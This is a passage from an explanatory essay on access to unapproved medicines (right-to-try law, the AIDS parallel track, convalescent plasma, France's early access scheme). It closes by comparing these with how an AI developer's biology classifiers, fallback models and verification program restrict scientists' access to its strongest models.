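Griffith rejected the Alliance's account of history. The group had stressed that the government only recently began to require proof that drugs work, but phase 2 and 3 trials also test safety. In 2006, for example, Pfizer stopped a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib in more than 15,000 patients because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. American governments had restricted dangerous drugs since at least 1736, when Virginia passed a law on dispensing. Rules on effectiveness came later partly because researchers did not have modern clinical trials until the twentieth century. Nor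 does the absence of old rules prove a right, since, as Griffith noted, speed limits are also recent and nobody has a constitutional right to drive as fast as they like.

The common-law arguments also failed. Necessity cannot excuse conduct that the legislature has considered and banned, as Congress had with the general sale of experimental drugs. The rule against preventing a rescue protects only "necessary" aid, and nobody knows during testing whether a drug is necessary. The majority cited an estimate that only 5% of cancer drugs entering trials win approval. Self-defence permits only reasonable force, and the Alliance conceded that experimental drugs could involve "enormous risks". *Cruzan* was based on the rule against forced treatment, which does not give anyone a right to obtain a product.

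The FDA therefore needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs was enough. Griffith relied on *Rutherford*, a 1979 case about the purported cancer drug laetrile. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a drug is unsafe even for a dying patient if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to injure or kill. The majority added that the Alliance could take its case to Congress.

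Rogers dissented, joined by Chief Judge Ginsburg. She accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake, even though nobody can know whether the car will stop in time. She also cited abortion law at the time, under which states could ban abortion late in pregnancy but had to allow it if the woman's life or health depended on it.

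The braking example is a good answer to the claim that only a proven drug can be necessary. It is less convincing about safety, because braking seldom makes a crash worse, while an untested drug can shorten a patient's life. Hindsight also makes the Alliance's case look stronger. Erbitux and Iressa both won approval, but a patient choosing after phase 1 could not have told them apart from the many drugs that would fail.

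Rogers's better argument was that the court should first decide whether people have a right to try to save their own lives, and only then ask whether the drugs' dangers justify limiting it. The majority treated those dangers as a reason to find no such right, so the FDA never had to show that a less restrictive rule would be inadequate. Griffith replied that a right to save one's life by any means would subject countless laws to the strictest review.

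The ruling did not settle whether early access is good policy. In *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, a writer at the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy called it abhorrent to deny dying people these drugs but thought the majority had the law right.

### What Congress enacted

States began passing right-to-try laws in the following decade. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for them, counts 41 that passed before Congress acted. The federal *Right to Try Act of 2017* became law on 30 May 2018 and created a national route alongside expanded access.

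A patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor in good standing must certify the last two conditions, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so. The Act sets no maximum life expectancy, although its supporters usually speak of terminal illness.

To qualify, a drug must have completed phase 1 and not be approved by the FDA for any use. The company must either have applied for approval or be testing the drug in a trial designed to provide the main evidence that it works. Development must be ongoing, and the drug cannot be under a clinical hold. Because the FDA can place a company's trials on hold, it keeps some indirect control over this route.

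For a drug that meets these conditions, neither the FDA nor an IRB has to approve the individual request, as FDA's *Right to Try* confirms. If the doctor and the company agree, treatment can go ahead without anyone else checking whether the dose is sensible or the risk reasonable. Some rules on investigational drugs still apply, including a limit on what the company can charge.

The patient must give written informed consent, but Congress did not define the term and exempted this route from 21 CFR part 50, which specifies what a consent form must contain under expanded access. A doctor could explain the phase 1 results in detail or hand over a brief form, and the Act gives no standard for judging whether the brief form is enough. A legal representative can consent for a child, but the Act doesn't require anyone to ask the child. State law or hospital policy may require more.

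Patients also lose most of the right to sue that they keep under expanded access. If a company follows the Act, it is not liable for harm from the drug. Doctors and others who provide the drug are liable only for serious misconduct, such as gross negligence or recklessness. No one is liable under the Act for refusing to provide a drug.

Another provision addresses companies' fear that a patient's death could ruin a drug's chances. The FDA may not delay approval or count a patient's outcome against the drug because of that outcome unless it is critical to judging safety. The head of the relevant FDA centre, or someone more senior, must make that decision and justify it to the company in writing. The company can also ask the FDA to consider outcomes, which lets it put forward good ones.

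### Twenty-one drugs and an unknown number of patients

Few companies have used the Act. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. The total is 21, or fewer if some drugs were counted in more than one period. The FDA did not use outcomes from any of these drugs when reviewing a drug for approval.

Nobody outside the FDA knows how many patients received these drugs. Companies must tell the agency how many patients they treated, but the Act requires the agency to publish only the number of drugs. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, a 2026 article from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project, reports that the White House offered no support for the claim and that the FDA did not answer a request for patient numbers.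 The drug count cannot disprove the claim, since one drug can go to many people. Even a full patient count wouldn't show how many lived longer because of treatment.

The fact-checkers also cite a survey of 238 community oncologists. About 46% had tried to get a drug through expanded access, compared with 14% through right to try. Doctors have some reason to prefer expanded access, the older route, because it gives them a second opinion from the FDA and an ethics review.

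The Act changed little, mainly because it removed the need for FDA permission, which the agency already gave for about 99% of expanded access requests. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told the fact-checkers that companies were far more likely than the agency to refuse. Companies can still refuse under the Act. In 2019, a patient with the nerve disease ALS who is named in the law's title still could not get treatment because companies declined to provide it.

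The liability shield and the limit on using outcomes were Congress's attempt to make companies more willing, but they addressed only two of the companies' reasons for refusing. A company still needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug widely. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at NYU, says large companies therefore have no real incentive to avoid the agency when they provide a drug early. Johnson & Johnson's policy requires FDA oversight.

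### What supporters and critics conclude

Supporters can defend the Act even if few people use it. In a statement attached to the law, the Senate said that it expands patients' liberty and involves an "informed assumption of risk". On this view, dying adults should not need an official's permission to take a risk with their own bodies, and a refusal rate of 1% still leaves some people without their last option. Goldwater publishes accounts of patients who got treatment under the state and federal laws, and supporters and critics agree that the campaign made expanded access better known. The argument from principle is serious, but it does not support Goldwater's claim that the law has a "proven track record", and the institute says that privacy laws prevent it from tracking how many patients have used the law.

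Jeffrey Singer, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the Act in 2018 but now thinks it failed because it did not go far enough. In Reason's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, he argues that Congress left the FDA in control of final approval, so companies avoid anything that might jeopardise it. He would let independent organisations publish competing assessments of a drug's safety and effectiveness, and leave the decision to willing patients, doctors and companies. Companies would not be forced to supply drugs.

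Singer's proposal would address companies' incentives more directly than the Act does. But certifiers would need good trials to assess, and early sales could make it harder to recruit patients for those trials. Singer accepts that weak or unsafe treatments are a legitimate concern, but thinks delay is worse for people who are dying. The Cato Institute also proposes smaller changes to expanded access, such as treatment plans that the FDA approves in advance for any doctor to use, and a reply to each request within 24 to 48 hours. These changes would probably result in less lost evidence, since the FDA would still review the plans.

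Bateman-House and Holly Fernandez Lynch, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in their 2024 essay *Trump gave patients a "right to try." It hasn't helped them* that right to try has not helped patients. Bateman-House emphasises that under right to try the FDA cannot correct a treatment plan before it begins. The findings of Jarow's team suggest that this power does protect patients. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes right-to-try laws for similar reasons.

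The critics have the stronger argument about access, because FDA review was not the main obstacle. Their warnings about safety are harder to test, because few people appear to have used the Act and the FDA publishes no outcomes that would show whether those patients did worse without its review.

### Montana and the newer state laws

States have continued to go further than Congress. By 2026, 17 had laws on treatments designed around a patient's own genetic code, and New Hampshire had a broader right-to-try law for terminal illness. Montana has gone furthest. In 2023 it extended right to try to all patients, terminally ill or not. A supporter quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Montana Bucks the FDA, Establishes Biotech and Longevity Hub* (2025) says that law left questions about liability, payment and regulation unanswered. In 2025 a second law, SB 535, created licensed experimental treatment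 centres.

Montana's detailed rules took effect on 25 July 2026 (Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services, *Notice of Adoption*, 2026). A company pays $12,500 to apply to a review board. If the board approves, the company can sell the drug through the centres at a price it sets itself. The early testing may have involved as few as 10 healthy people, according to Hamzelou's *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (2026). The first centre will probably open around the end of 2026. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval in September, with at least ten submissions expected over the next year.

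Montana has replaced the FDA's review with review by boards. Each centre must set up a board or contract with one, and members may not have conflicts of interest involving the centres they review, according to *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*. Patients need only have considered other approved options, whereas the federal Act requires them to have exhausted those options. A board can judge whether early results look acceptable, but it cannot supply the missing evidence of benefit, which phase 1 trials are not designed to produce.

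Montana requires more for consent than Congress did. Mondaq's *Montana's Draft Rules For Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* describes a signed agreement that must record the patient's consent, name the treatment and its trial phase, detail the expected costs and include the state's text on immunity from lawsuits. The draft also made each centre's medical director responsible for tracking outcomes. Montana could produce a better record than the federal Act has, but only if the centres publish what they find.

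Montana's most important change may be to let companies charge enough to make a profit. Under the federal Act, a company can recover only its direct costs, so treating a patient brings little reward. Montana's rule gives companies a reason to provide a drug without requiring them to. But access may then depend on what a patient can pay, and a company can earn money from a drug that later proves useless.

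Companies also take a legal risk. The federal exemption applies only when the patient has a life-threatening disease and the company charges no more than the federal limit. Mondaq's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways To Access Experimental Treatments?* warns companies to consider how taking part could affect their dealings with the FDA, their insurance and their investors. Companies that most want national approval have the most to lose, so Montana may mainly attract those that are short of money or willing to take unusual risks.

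### A right not to be blocked and a right to be supplied

The Abigail Alliance asked only for the government to step aside. Rogers emphasised in both of her opinions that it did not ask for treatment at public expense. Griffith's majority asked whether the necessity argument would also let dying patients force companies to provide drugs, and noted that the Alliance had offered little detail. The Senate answered that question for the 2018 Act by stating that the law does not "establish a positive right to any party or individual".

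A right not to be blocked protects an agreement between a patient and a willing supplier. It helps when the government is the obstacle, as the Alliance believed it was, but does little for a patient whom every company has turned down. A right to be supplied would place a duty on the company. Lawmakers would then have to decide who pays, who goes first when doses are scarce, and whether a company must treat patients even when doing so harms its trials.

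Neither Congress nor Singer wanted to impose that duty, but a patient could reasonably read the name "right to try" as a promise of treatment. The developer of a withheld AI system usually both decides who gets access and provides it, so a right against government interference would seldom help an applicant.

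## Programs that treated large groups before approval

A large access program can draw volunteers away from trials, and it can also leave doctors giving a drug to many patients without learning whether it works. Researchers feared losing volunteers in 1989, when the AIDS drug ddI went to thousands of patients before its trials had finished enrolling. In 2020, American doctors gave convalescent plasma to about 95,000 COVID-19 patients in a program that could not show whether the plasma helped. France has since tried to provide access while gathering evidence by requiring data on each patient.

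### AIDS activists and the parallel track

In the late 1980s AZT was the only licensed drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Many patients could not tolerate it or got sicker despite taking it. Advocates complained that the FDA's 1987 rules on expanded access demanded almost as much proof as final approval. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) reports their view that, in practice, the rules only gave patients access to a drug in the months between its last trial and the FDA's decision.

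In April 1988, ACT UP, an activist group based in New York, proposed a "parallel track" for earlier access. People who could not join a trial and had no other reasonable treatment would get promising drugs as soon as efficacy trials began. A broad coalition of AIDS groups backed the idea in August 1989. The coalition's statement covered patients whom standard treatment had failed, those too ill for a trial or too far from one, and those who had to keep taking medicines that a trial banned. Some activists wanted the drugs for anyone willing to take an informed risk, including people eligible for a trial.

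Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's main AIDS research institute, at first opposed anything that competed with trials. Activists convinced him that expanded access need not compete with them if it took only people who could not enter a trial. Expanded access might also help research, because some trial participants were breaking the rules of their studies and might comply better if a trial was not their only way to get a drug. Fauci endorsed the parallel track in June 1989 without warning the FDA.

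ddI, also called didanosine, became the test case. Its maker, Bristol-Myers, and the FDA wanted a narrow release, while the activists wanted full individual choice. They settled on patients with no other options. On 28 September 1989, the government announced three trials for 2,600 patients, together with free ddI for people who could not tolerate AZT or whom it was failing. Anyone able to join a trial was supposed to do that instead.

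### What happened to the ddI trials

By June 1990, more than 9,000 patients had received ddI through expanded access and about 1,000 had joined the three ddI trials, according to Medtech Insight's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*. Recruitment to the trials had fallen from between 40 and 60 patients a week to 11. Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher quoted in Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access*, thought expanded access had probably delayed the licensing of ddI and a similar drug, ddC. One ddC trial had recruited 3 of the 300 patients it needed. A rule that sends eligible patients to the ddI trials doesn't help a trial of a different drug, which has to recruit from people who may already be taking ddI.

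Daniel Hoth, who ran the AIDS program at Fauci's institute, was not persuaded. He said that the ddI trials had recruited as fast in their first six months as any AIDS trials ever had, and that patients had become more willing to take AZT after studies showed that a lower dose worked as well with far less toxicity. Bristol-Myers blamed newspaper reports in March 1990 of a much higher death rate in expanded access than in the trials, which one Harvard academic called a disgrace. Nichols (1991) recounts in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* that the FDA, the company and patient advocates replied that the expanded access patients had been sicker to begin with. They probably were, since the program was for people who were too ill for trials or had run out of treatments. The company said the reports also put people off the trials, but admitted that it could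 not separate this effect from that of the program itself.

Strict entry criteria may also have reduced enrollment in the trials. Researchers told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that it was too easy to rule someone out of a trial and lose them to the parallel track.

The clearest mistake was supplying ddI to the expanded access program about eight weeks before supplying it to the trials, which Fauci called "a head start" rather than a parallel track. Hoth estimated that several thousand patients entered the program during those weeks.

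Nobody could settle the dispute because the organisers had not set up an independent evaluation, an omission Levi criticised at the time. According to Pink Sheet, the trials eventually involved more than 2,300 patients, so expanded access did not ruin them. It may well have slowed them, but the evidence does not show by how much.

The FDA approved ddI in October 1991 based on blood tests, before the main trials had finished. By then over 23,000 people had received it free, and NIH's *Videx® Expanding Possibilities* credits safety data from the program with helping to speed approval. Pike and Nicaise (1993), in *The didanosine expanded access program*, used its first 7,806 patients to study harms such as pancreatitis and nerve damage. Pike, Daniels and colleagues (1994), in *Expanded Distribution of an Investigational Drug*, reported that on-site audits confirmed the data were valid. A large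 program can therefore teach doctors much about side effects, especially ones that patients rarely get for other reasons, but it took a trial to show how ddI affected the disease. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb's Videx (ddI) Receives Expanded Indication* describes results suggesting that switching from AZT to ddI delayed progression to AIDS but did not reduce deaths among people who already had it.

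The government's draft rules for later drugs, published in May 1990, required trials to begin enrolling no later than the parallel track did. Manufacturers had to assess the likely effect on recruitment. A monitoring board would compare safety data from the two groups and could recommend stopping the program.

Some activists also came to think they had asked for too little evidence. Harrington (1993), in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, wrote that victories such as the parallel track had created new problems. Gregg Gonsalves of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), an AIDS research advocacy group, complained in POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* that nobody could say when patients should start AZT or switch to ddI. In 1994 TAG asked the FDA not to rush saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug. Instead of ordinary expanded access, it wanted a large, simple trial comparing two doses with a placebo,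 according to POZ. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that the proposed trial would include 18,000 people. Many patients feared that TAG was taking a promising drug away from them, although the trial would have supplied it to far more people than most trials do.

### Convalescent plasma in 2020

Convalescent plasma contains antibodies from people who have recovered from an infection, and doctors have used it to treat infections for more than a century. In March 2020, they could get it for COVID-19 patients only through a trial or by filing an emergency request for each patient. One New York institution filed 45 such requests in two weeks. On 3 April, the Mayo Clinic opened a national expanded access program with federal funding. Any licensed US doctor could take part, and Mayo's institutional review board covered every hospital.

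Mayo had planned for 5,000 patients. By 23 August the program had enrolled 105,717, of whom about 95,000 had received plasma, according to *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). The program reached all 50 states, including places with no COVID-19 trials. Fewer than 1% of patients had serious adverse events, and 25.2% died within 30 days.

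That death rate cannot show whether plasma worked, because the program had no control group. Without plasma, 30% of the same patients might have died, or 20%. As the program grew and infections surged, the organisers also asked hospitals for less clinical detail about each patient.

Researchers tried to make up for the missing control group by comparing patients who had received plasma with different antibody levels. Joyner, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent Plasma Antibody Levels and the Risk of Death from Covid-19*, measured the antibodies in plasma given to 3,082 patients. Medical Xpress (2021) gives the 30-day death rates as 22.3% for plasma with the most antibodies, 27.4% for the middle group and 29.6% for plasma with the fewest. According to a University of Washington summary (2021), among patients not on a ventilator, the risk of death was about a third lower with the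 highest-antibody plasma than with the lowest. There was no clear difference among patients on ventilators.

This was better evidence than most unrandomised comparisons provide, because the researchers measured antibodies only afterwards, so doctors could hardly have saved the best plasma for the patients most likely to live. But everyone in the study had received plasma, so the same death rates could have resulted from antibody-rich plasma saving lives or antibody-poor plasma doing harm. The 3,082 patients were also only about 3% of those treated, and the hospitals that got antibody-rich plasma may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

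The FDA authorised emergency use of convalescent plasma on 23 August 2020. It reviewed the program's data as part of the evidence, according to AJMC's *High-Antibody Convalescent Plasma Associated With Lower Mortality Among Patients With COVID-19*. Doctors no longer needed the program, which stopped enrolling at once, and plasma became easier to get outside a trial.

Britain instead tested antibody-rich plasma in RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned 11,558 patients in 177 hospitals to usual care with or without the plasma. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, report that 1,399 of 5,795 patients given plasma (24%) died within 28 days, as did 1,408 of 5,763 given usual care alone (24%). When these results were combined with those of ten smaller trials, the death rate with plasma was 0.98 times the rate without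 it, with a plausible range of 0.91 to 1.06.

The result also weakens the hopeful interpretation of the dose comparison. About 95% of RECOVERY's patients were not on ventilators when they joined, the group in which rich plasma had seemed most effective. RECOVERY's plasma also had to meet a stricter antibody threshold than the FDA's threshold for rich plasma.

A more favourable review, *Convalescent Plasma Therapy for COVID-19*, argues that several trials gave plasma too late or used plasma that was too weak. It reports pooled 28-day survival of 88% with plasma and 79% without. RECOVERY can have had little influence on those figures, since survival there was 76% in both groups and it had about eight times as much information as the ten other trials combined. The review's point about timing is fairer, because RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital, typically nine days after their first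 symptoms, so its result does not rule out a benefit earlier in the illness.

The American program treated about 16 times as many people with plasma as the British RECOVERY trial did, but its data could not show whether plasma helped them. If the program had randomly assigned one in eight of its patients to either plasma or usual care, those patients would have formed a trial as large as RECOVERY.

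### France's duty to collect data

In July 2021, France merged its older early access schemes into two. One of them, called early access, is for drugs on their way to the market. The drug must treat a serious, rare or disabling disease that has no suitable treatment, and the patient must be unable to wait. The drug must also be presumed innovative, and trial results must give strong grounds to presume that it is safe and effective.

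In France, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), a public body that also assesses medicines for reimbursement, decides whether to grant early access to a drug. If the drug is not yet approved, the medicines regulator first judges the evidence on safety and efficacy. The company has to apply, so patients have no right to be supplied. But *Advancing early access policies for innovative cancer drugs* reports that public health insurance pays for the drug at a price the company sets. This gives companies a much better reason to take part than American rules do.

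In *Early Access To Medicinal Products In France*, Crespel, Roux and colleagues (2025) counted 180 decisions in the first two years, 80% of them favourable. They estimate that over 100,000 patients benefited and that coverage began about nine months sooner than it otherwise would have. HAS later assessed 86 of the drugs for regular reimbursement and found some added clinical value in 78% of them. This suggests that HAS mostly picked worthwhile drugs, although it was in effect judging its own earlier decisions.

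Each authorisation comes with a protocol that sets out how doctors should use the drug and what data they must collect on every patient, but the data requirements vary a lot. In *Real-World Data From Early Access Programs In France*, Thomassin, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) reviewed 98 protocols and found that only 52 planned to track whether the drug worked, and 32 of those asked patients for their own assessments. Regulators had already approved the drug in about 60% of cases, which may explain some of the gaps. For an unapproved drug, recording only who took it and what side effects they had would repeat the weakness of the plasma program.

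France can fill some gaps in the data doctors report by using its national health records, which cover more than 99% of the population. *Real-world use and survival outcomes of sacituzumab govitecan* used these records to follow people treated with that breast cancer drug. The records can show how long patients lived even when busy doctors do not return forms, but they do not provide a control group.

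Article 83 of the EU's Regulation 726/2004 lets member states supply an unauthorised medicine to a group of patients who have a life-threatening, long-lasting or seriously debilitating disease and no satisfactory authorised treatment. The medicine must be in trials, or its maker must have applied for EU-wide approval. The European Medicines Agency can recommend which patients should receive it and on what conditions, but each country decides whether to run a program.

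### What a program must record

Researchers can learn from an access program only if it registers every patient before treatment starts. The entry should include how ill the patient is, which other treatments they are taking and exactly what they receive. Nobody could properly judge the deaths among ddI patients without a record of how ill they were when treatment began. Patients given plasma received doses of unknown strength because there was no measure of antibodies at the time.

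The organisers should check the same outcomes on the same dates for everyone, including those who stopped treatment. They should also count the people they turned away and track recruitment to any trial that needs similar patients.

Even complete records don't show what would have happened without the treatment, so a program should include a comparison where it can. If there is too little of a drug for everyone, a lottery among equally suitable patients is a fair way to share it and creates a control group without adding to the burden on patients. If there is enough, organisers can randomly assign different doses. Mayo could have compared one unit of plasma with two, though this would not have shown whether plasma was better than no plasma.

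Voluntary reports are a poor substitute. People who recover have the energy and motive to write, while those who die cannot, and those who don't improve often see nothing to report. The patient stories that right-to-try campaigners publish have this flaw, and testimonials from users of a withheld AI model would too.

Researchers can make the same mistake with formal data. Harrington describes a US Army study of an HIV vaccine, gp160, in 30 people who were already infected. The investigators afterwards divided them into "responders" and "nonresponders" and suggested that the vaccine might have slowed the disease in the responders. But the responders had started with healthier immune systems. A later talk described good results in the "first 15" patients, but those 15 had been selected, and the full group of 30 showed no significant improvement. Congress nevertheless set aside $20 million for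 a large trial.

### Whether dying patients owe data

The main objection is that dying people do not owe anyone evidence. *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* points out that the parallel track withholds treatment from patients who are eligible for a trial, to gain knowledge for others. The FDA gave no philosophical justification for this when it adopted the policy. In a pandemic, many people could die before a trial begins. The more libertarian AIDS activists had similarly concluded that eligibility for a trial should not stop anyone from getting the drug another way.

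This is a strong argument against forcing people into randomised trials. A patient who accepts the chance of a placebo may give up something valuable, and the benefit may go entirely to strangers. The argument is much weaker against keeping records. A blood test that the doctor would order anyway, or a phone call after 30 days, is little burden on the patient, and the duty can fall on companies and doctors instead, as it does in France.

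Patients also need the evidence. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian doctors' group, argued in 1989 that people with a right to choose among untested drugs would not know enough to choose well. Gonsalves complained that someone with HIV might have to decide several times over the years whether to start, switch or stop a drug. Each decision depended on what earlier patients' treatment had shown. Patients who ask for a drug after phase 1 already rely on people who took it before them.

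Researchers also cannot always collect the evidence later. The Treatment Action Group (1995) warned that many patients were unwilling to join controlled studies once a drug was approved. RECOVERY began randomising patients to plasma on 28 May 2020, eight weeks after Mayo's program opened. Doctors that spring could reasonably say that their patients had no time to wait for a trial, but most of the Americans who received plasma through the program by late August could have been offered a place in a similar trial.

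## Life scientists and restricted biology capabilities

Unlike the AIDS patients who asked for ddI, which was not yet on sale, many biologists who want exceptional access already pay for Claude Fable. But Fable diverts their professional questions to a weaker model, and only vetted users of its twin, Claude Mythos, get the stronger model's answers to such questions.

### How Fable screens biology questions

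Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers check whether a user is asking for a restricted biology task or the model is producing a harmful answer. When a classifier flags either one, a fallback model takes over. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the fallback was Claude Opus 5. The user can see the switch and normally still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

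Anthropic trains the classifiers on a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. It wants to block clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but close enough to prohibited ones that a classifier might misjudge them. A wider margin lets through fewer dangerous requests but also fewer harmless ones.

The dual-use category is large because medicine often starts with something dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the snake venom components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with either project could look much like the early stages of an attack, and Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to exploit the resemblance.

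Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that all safeguards outside the life sciences stay in place for biologists with access to Mythos.

The case for restricting biology capabilities rests mainly on Anthropic's own tests. The company says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker help they could not find elsewhere. It tested Mythos 5.1 with automated evaluations, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its policy, so it kept the same safeguards.

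Outsiders have had little chance to check that conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess for other risks, such as loss of control, but disclosed no outside review of chemical and biological risks. The critique calls Anthropic's evidence largely subjective and says Anthropic should either let the model use more computing power in the tests or explain why the amount it allowed was enough. If the model had too little computing power, the tests may have understated the danger. Biologists worry instead that Anthropic blocks more than the danger justifies. An independent assessment would help to address both concerns.

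### What the safeguards cost researchers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company promoted the model as far ahead of its rivals for drug discovery and scientific research, and that AI researchers objected when they learned that it rerouted biology and chemistry questions. Even a question about mitochondria could trigger this rerouting.

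Anthropic said it had expected the broad block to frustrate biologists. It could have held the model back until the classifiers improved, but it estimated that this would delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. The earlier release gave programmers and astronomers a better model sooner but was much less useful to biologists.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that retrained classifiers had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with more clinical tasks. Fable 5.2, released in November, cut the fallbacks by roughly another 40%. If both figures measure the same thing, about 9% of the original fallbacks remain.

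The two 85% figures may not measure the same thing. In August, Anthropic used the figure for biology fallbacks in general. When it launched Fable 5.1, it used the figure only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description fits better with the limits that remained after the August update. Fable still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

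Better classifiers alone will not solve that problem. When Fable diverts a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, Anthropic does not count this as an error, because the question is dual-use and the classifier is meant to divert it. The falling error figures therefore mostly reflect fewer wrongly diverted questions from patients, students and clinicians. A virologist could see almost no change even if the false positive rate fell to zero.

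How much a researcher loses also depends on how good the fallback is. The best evidence comes from protein design. Many drugs work by binding tightly to a target in the body, and designing a molecule that does so is an early step in developing them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent the resulting designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. On three targets from public competitions, Anthropic says the designs bound ten times as strongly as the best entries. According to a footnote, however, the comparison for one of these targets leaves out a competitor's design that attached to a different part of the target and bound about as well as Anthropic's.

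Mythos's lead over Anthropic's cheaper models is much smaller than its apparent lead over ordinary practice in those results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards on a later protein design benchmark. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had been offering only to vetted users since around the start of September, scored 79.1%. So by November, the cheaper Opus 5.5 could outscore Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed.

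In protein design, at least, an approved biologist gains more from the looser safeguards than from the stronger model. The published table has no score for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, which is the version an unapproved biologist gets, so the practical capability gap could be much wider than 2.5 points. The gap could also be wider in virology, which a benchmark of protein binders barely measures.

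Fallbacks also create a problem for researchers who have to publish their methods. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback. Suppose a team asks Fable to summarise 500 papers on infectious disease and the classifier flags 40 of them. A second model then summarises those 40, which are probably the papers closest to dangerous biology. The team could mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the papers.

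A biologist could win funding from Anthropic and still not be allowed to use its best model for the funded work. On 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but limited those working in biology and chemistry to Opus models. It also gives grants of usage credits, including up to $50,000 for work on rare genetic diseases.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

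Anthropic had opened its Life Sciences Verification Program to the first participants by late August 2026 and introduced it more widely in September. Approved professionals can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet (a cheaper line than Opus) with safeguards that allow more biology work.

The program offers a standard grant, which covers a team that must renew it every year, and a high-risk grant, which covers one project for six months. The standard grant depends mainly on whether Anthropic trusts the team, since its members may use the model for many purposes over a year. For the high-risk grant, the project's purpose matters as much as the people, so even a laboratory with an excellent record would have to justify the particular experiment.

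Tying riskier access to one project is sensible, but six months is short for laboratory work. A team might use the model to design a candidate vaccine in a week, then wait months for animal results before it knows which follow-up questions to ask. If its access has expired by then, the team will need a quick renewal or have to finish with a weaker model.

IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only in early September, when Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. By November, Anthropic was inviting life science researchers to apply. It has published no figures for applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the program admits most qualified biologists or only a few favoured laboratories. The FDA does report how many expanded access requests it receives and allows, so critics can debate what its 99% approval rate means.

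#### What approved users still may not do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies to approved users. It bans designing or producing biological and chemical weapons. It also bans modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality, transmissibility, virulence and resistance to medical treatment.

Taken literally, this rule would stop some protective research. Scientists make certain live vaccines by weakening a virus, which means adjusting its virulence. The rule appears under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic probably does not intend to ban vaccine work, but the policy does not explicitly exempt it. The section on hacking, by contrast, expressly permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. With a similar sentence for approved biology, vaccine researchers would know whether their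 work is allowed before they build a project around the model.

Under the policy, a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules, so a toxicologist does not break them just by repeatedly triggering the classifier. Anthropic can still warn, limit or suspend users it suspects of a violation.

#### Monitoring and stored data

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It then deletes the data unless an automated safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Monitoring is a reasonable condition of access, since approved users can change their plans and others can steal their accounts. But the work most likely to trigger a flag is also the most sensitive, and may include an unpublished viral sequence or a molecule that a company has not yet patented.

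Anthropic has developed an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, automated monitoring runs there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets better, but it relies on an institution to investigate its own scientists. Until the system is available, eligible customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity program who already have an agreement that Anthropic will keep none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

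#### The US government's part

Anthropic says it developed the program and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. It is also coordinating with the government on giving more organisations in the US and abroad access to Mythos. The announcement does not explain whether officials approve individual applicants, set the criteria or only advise.

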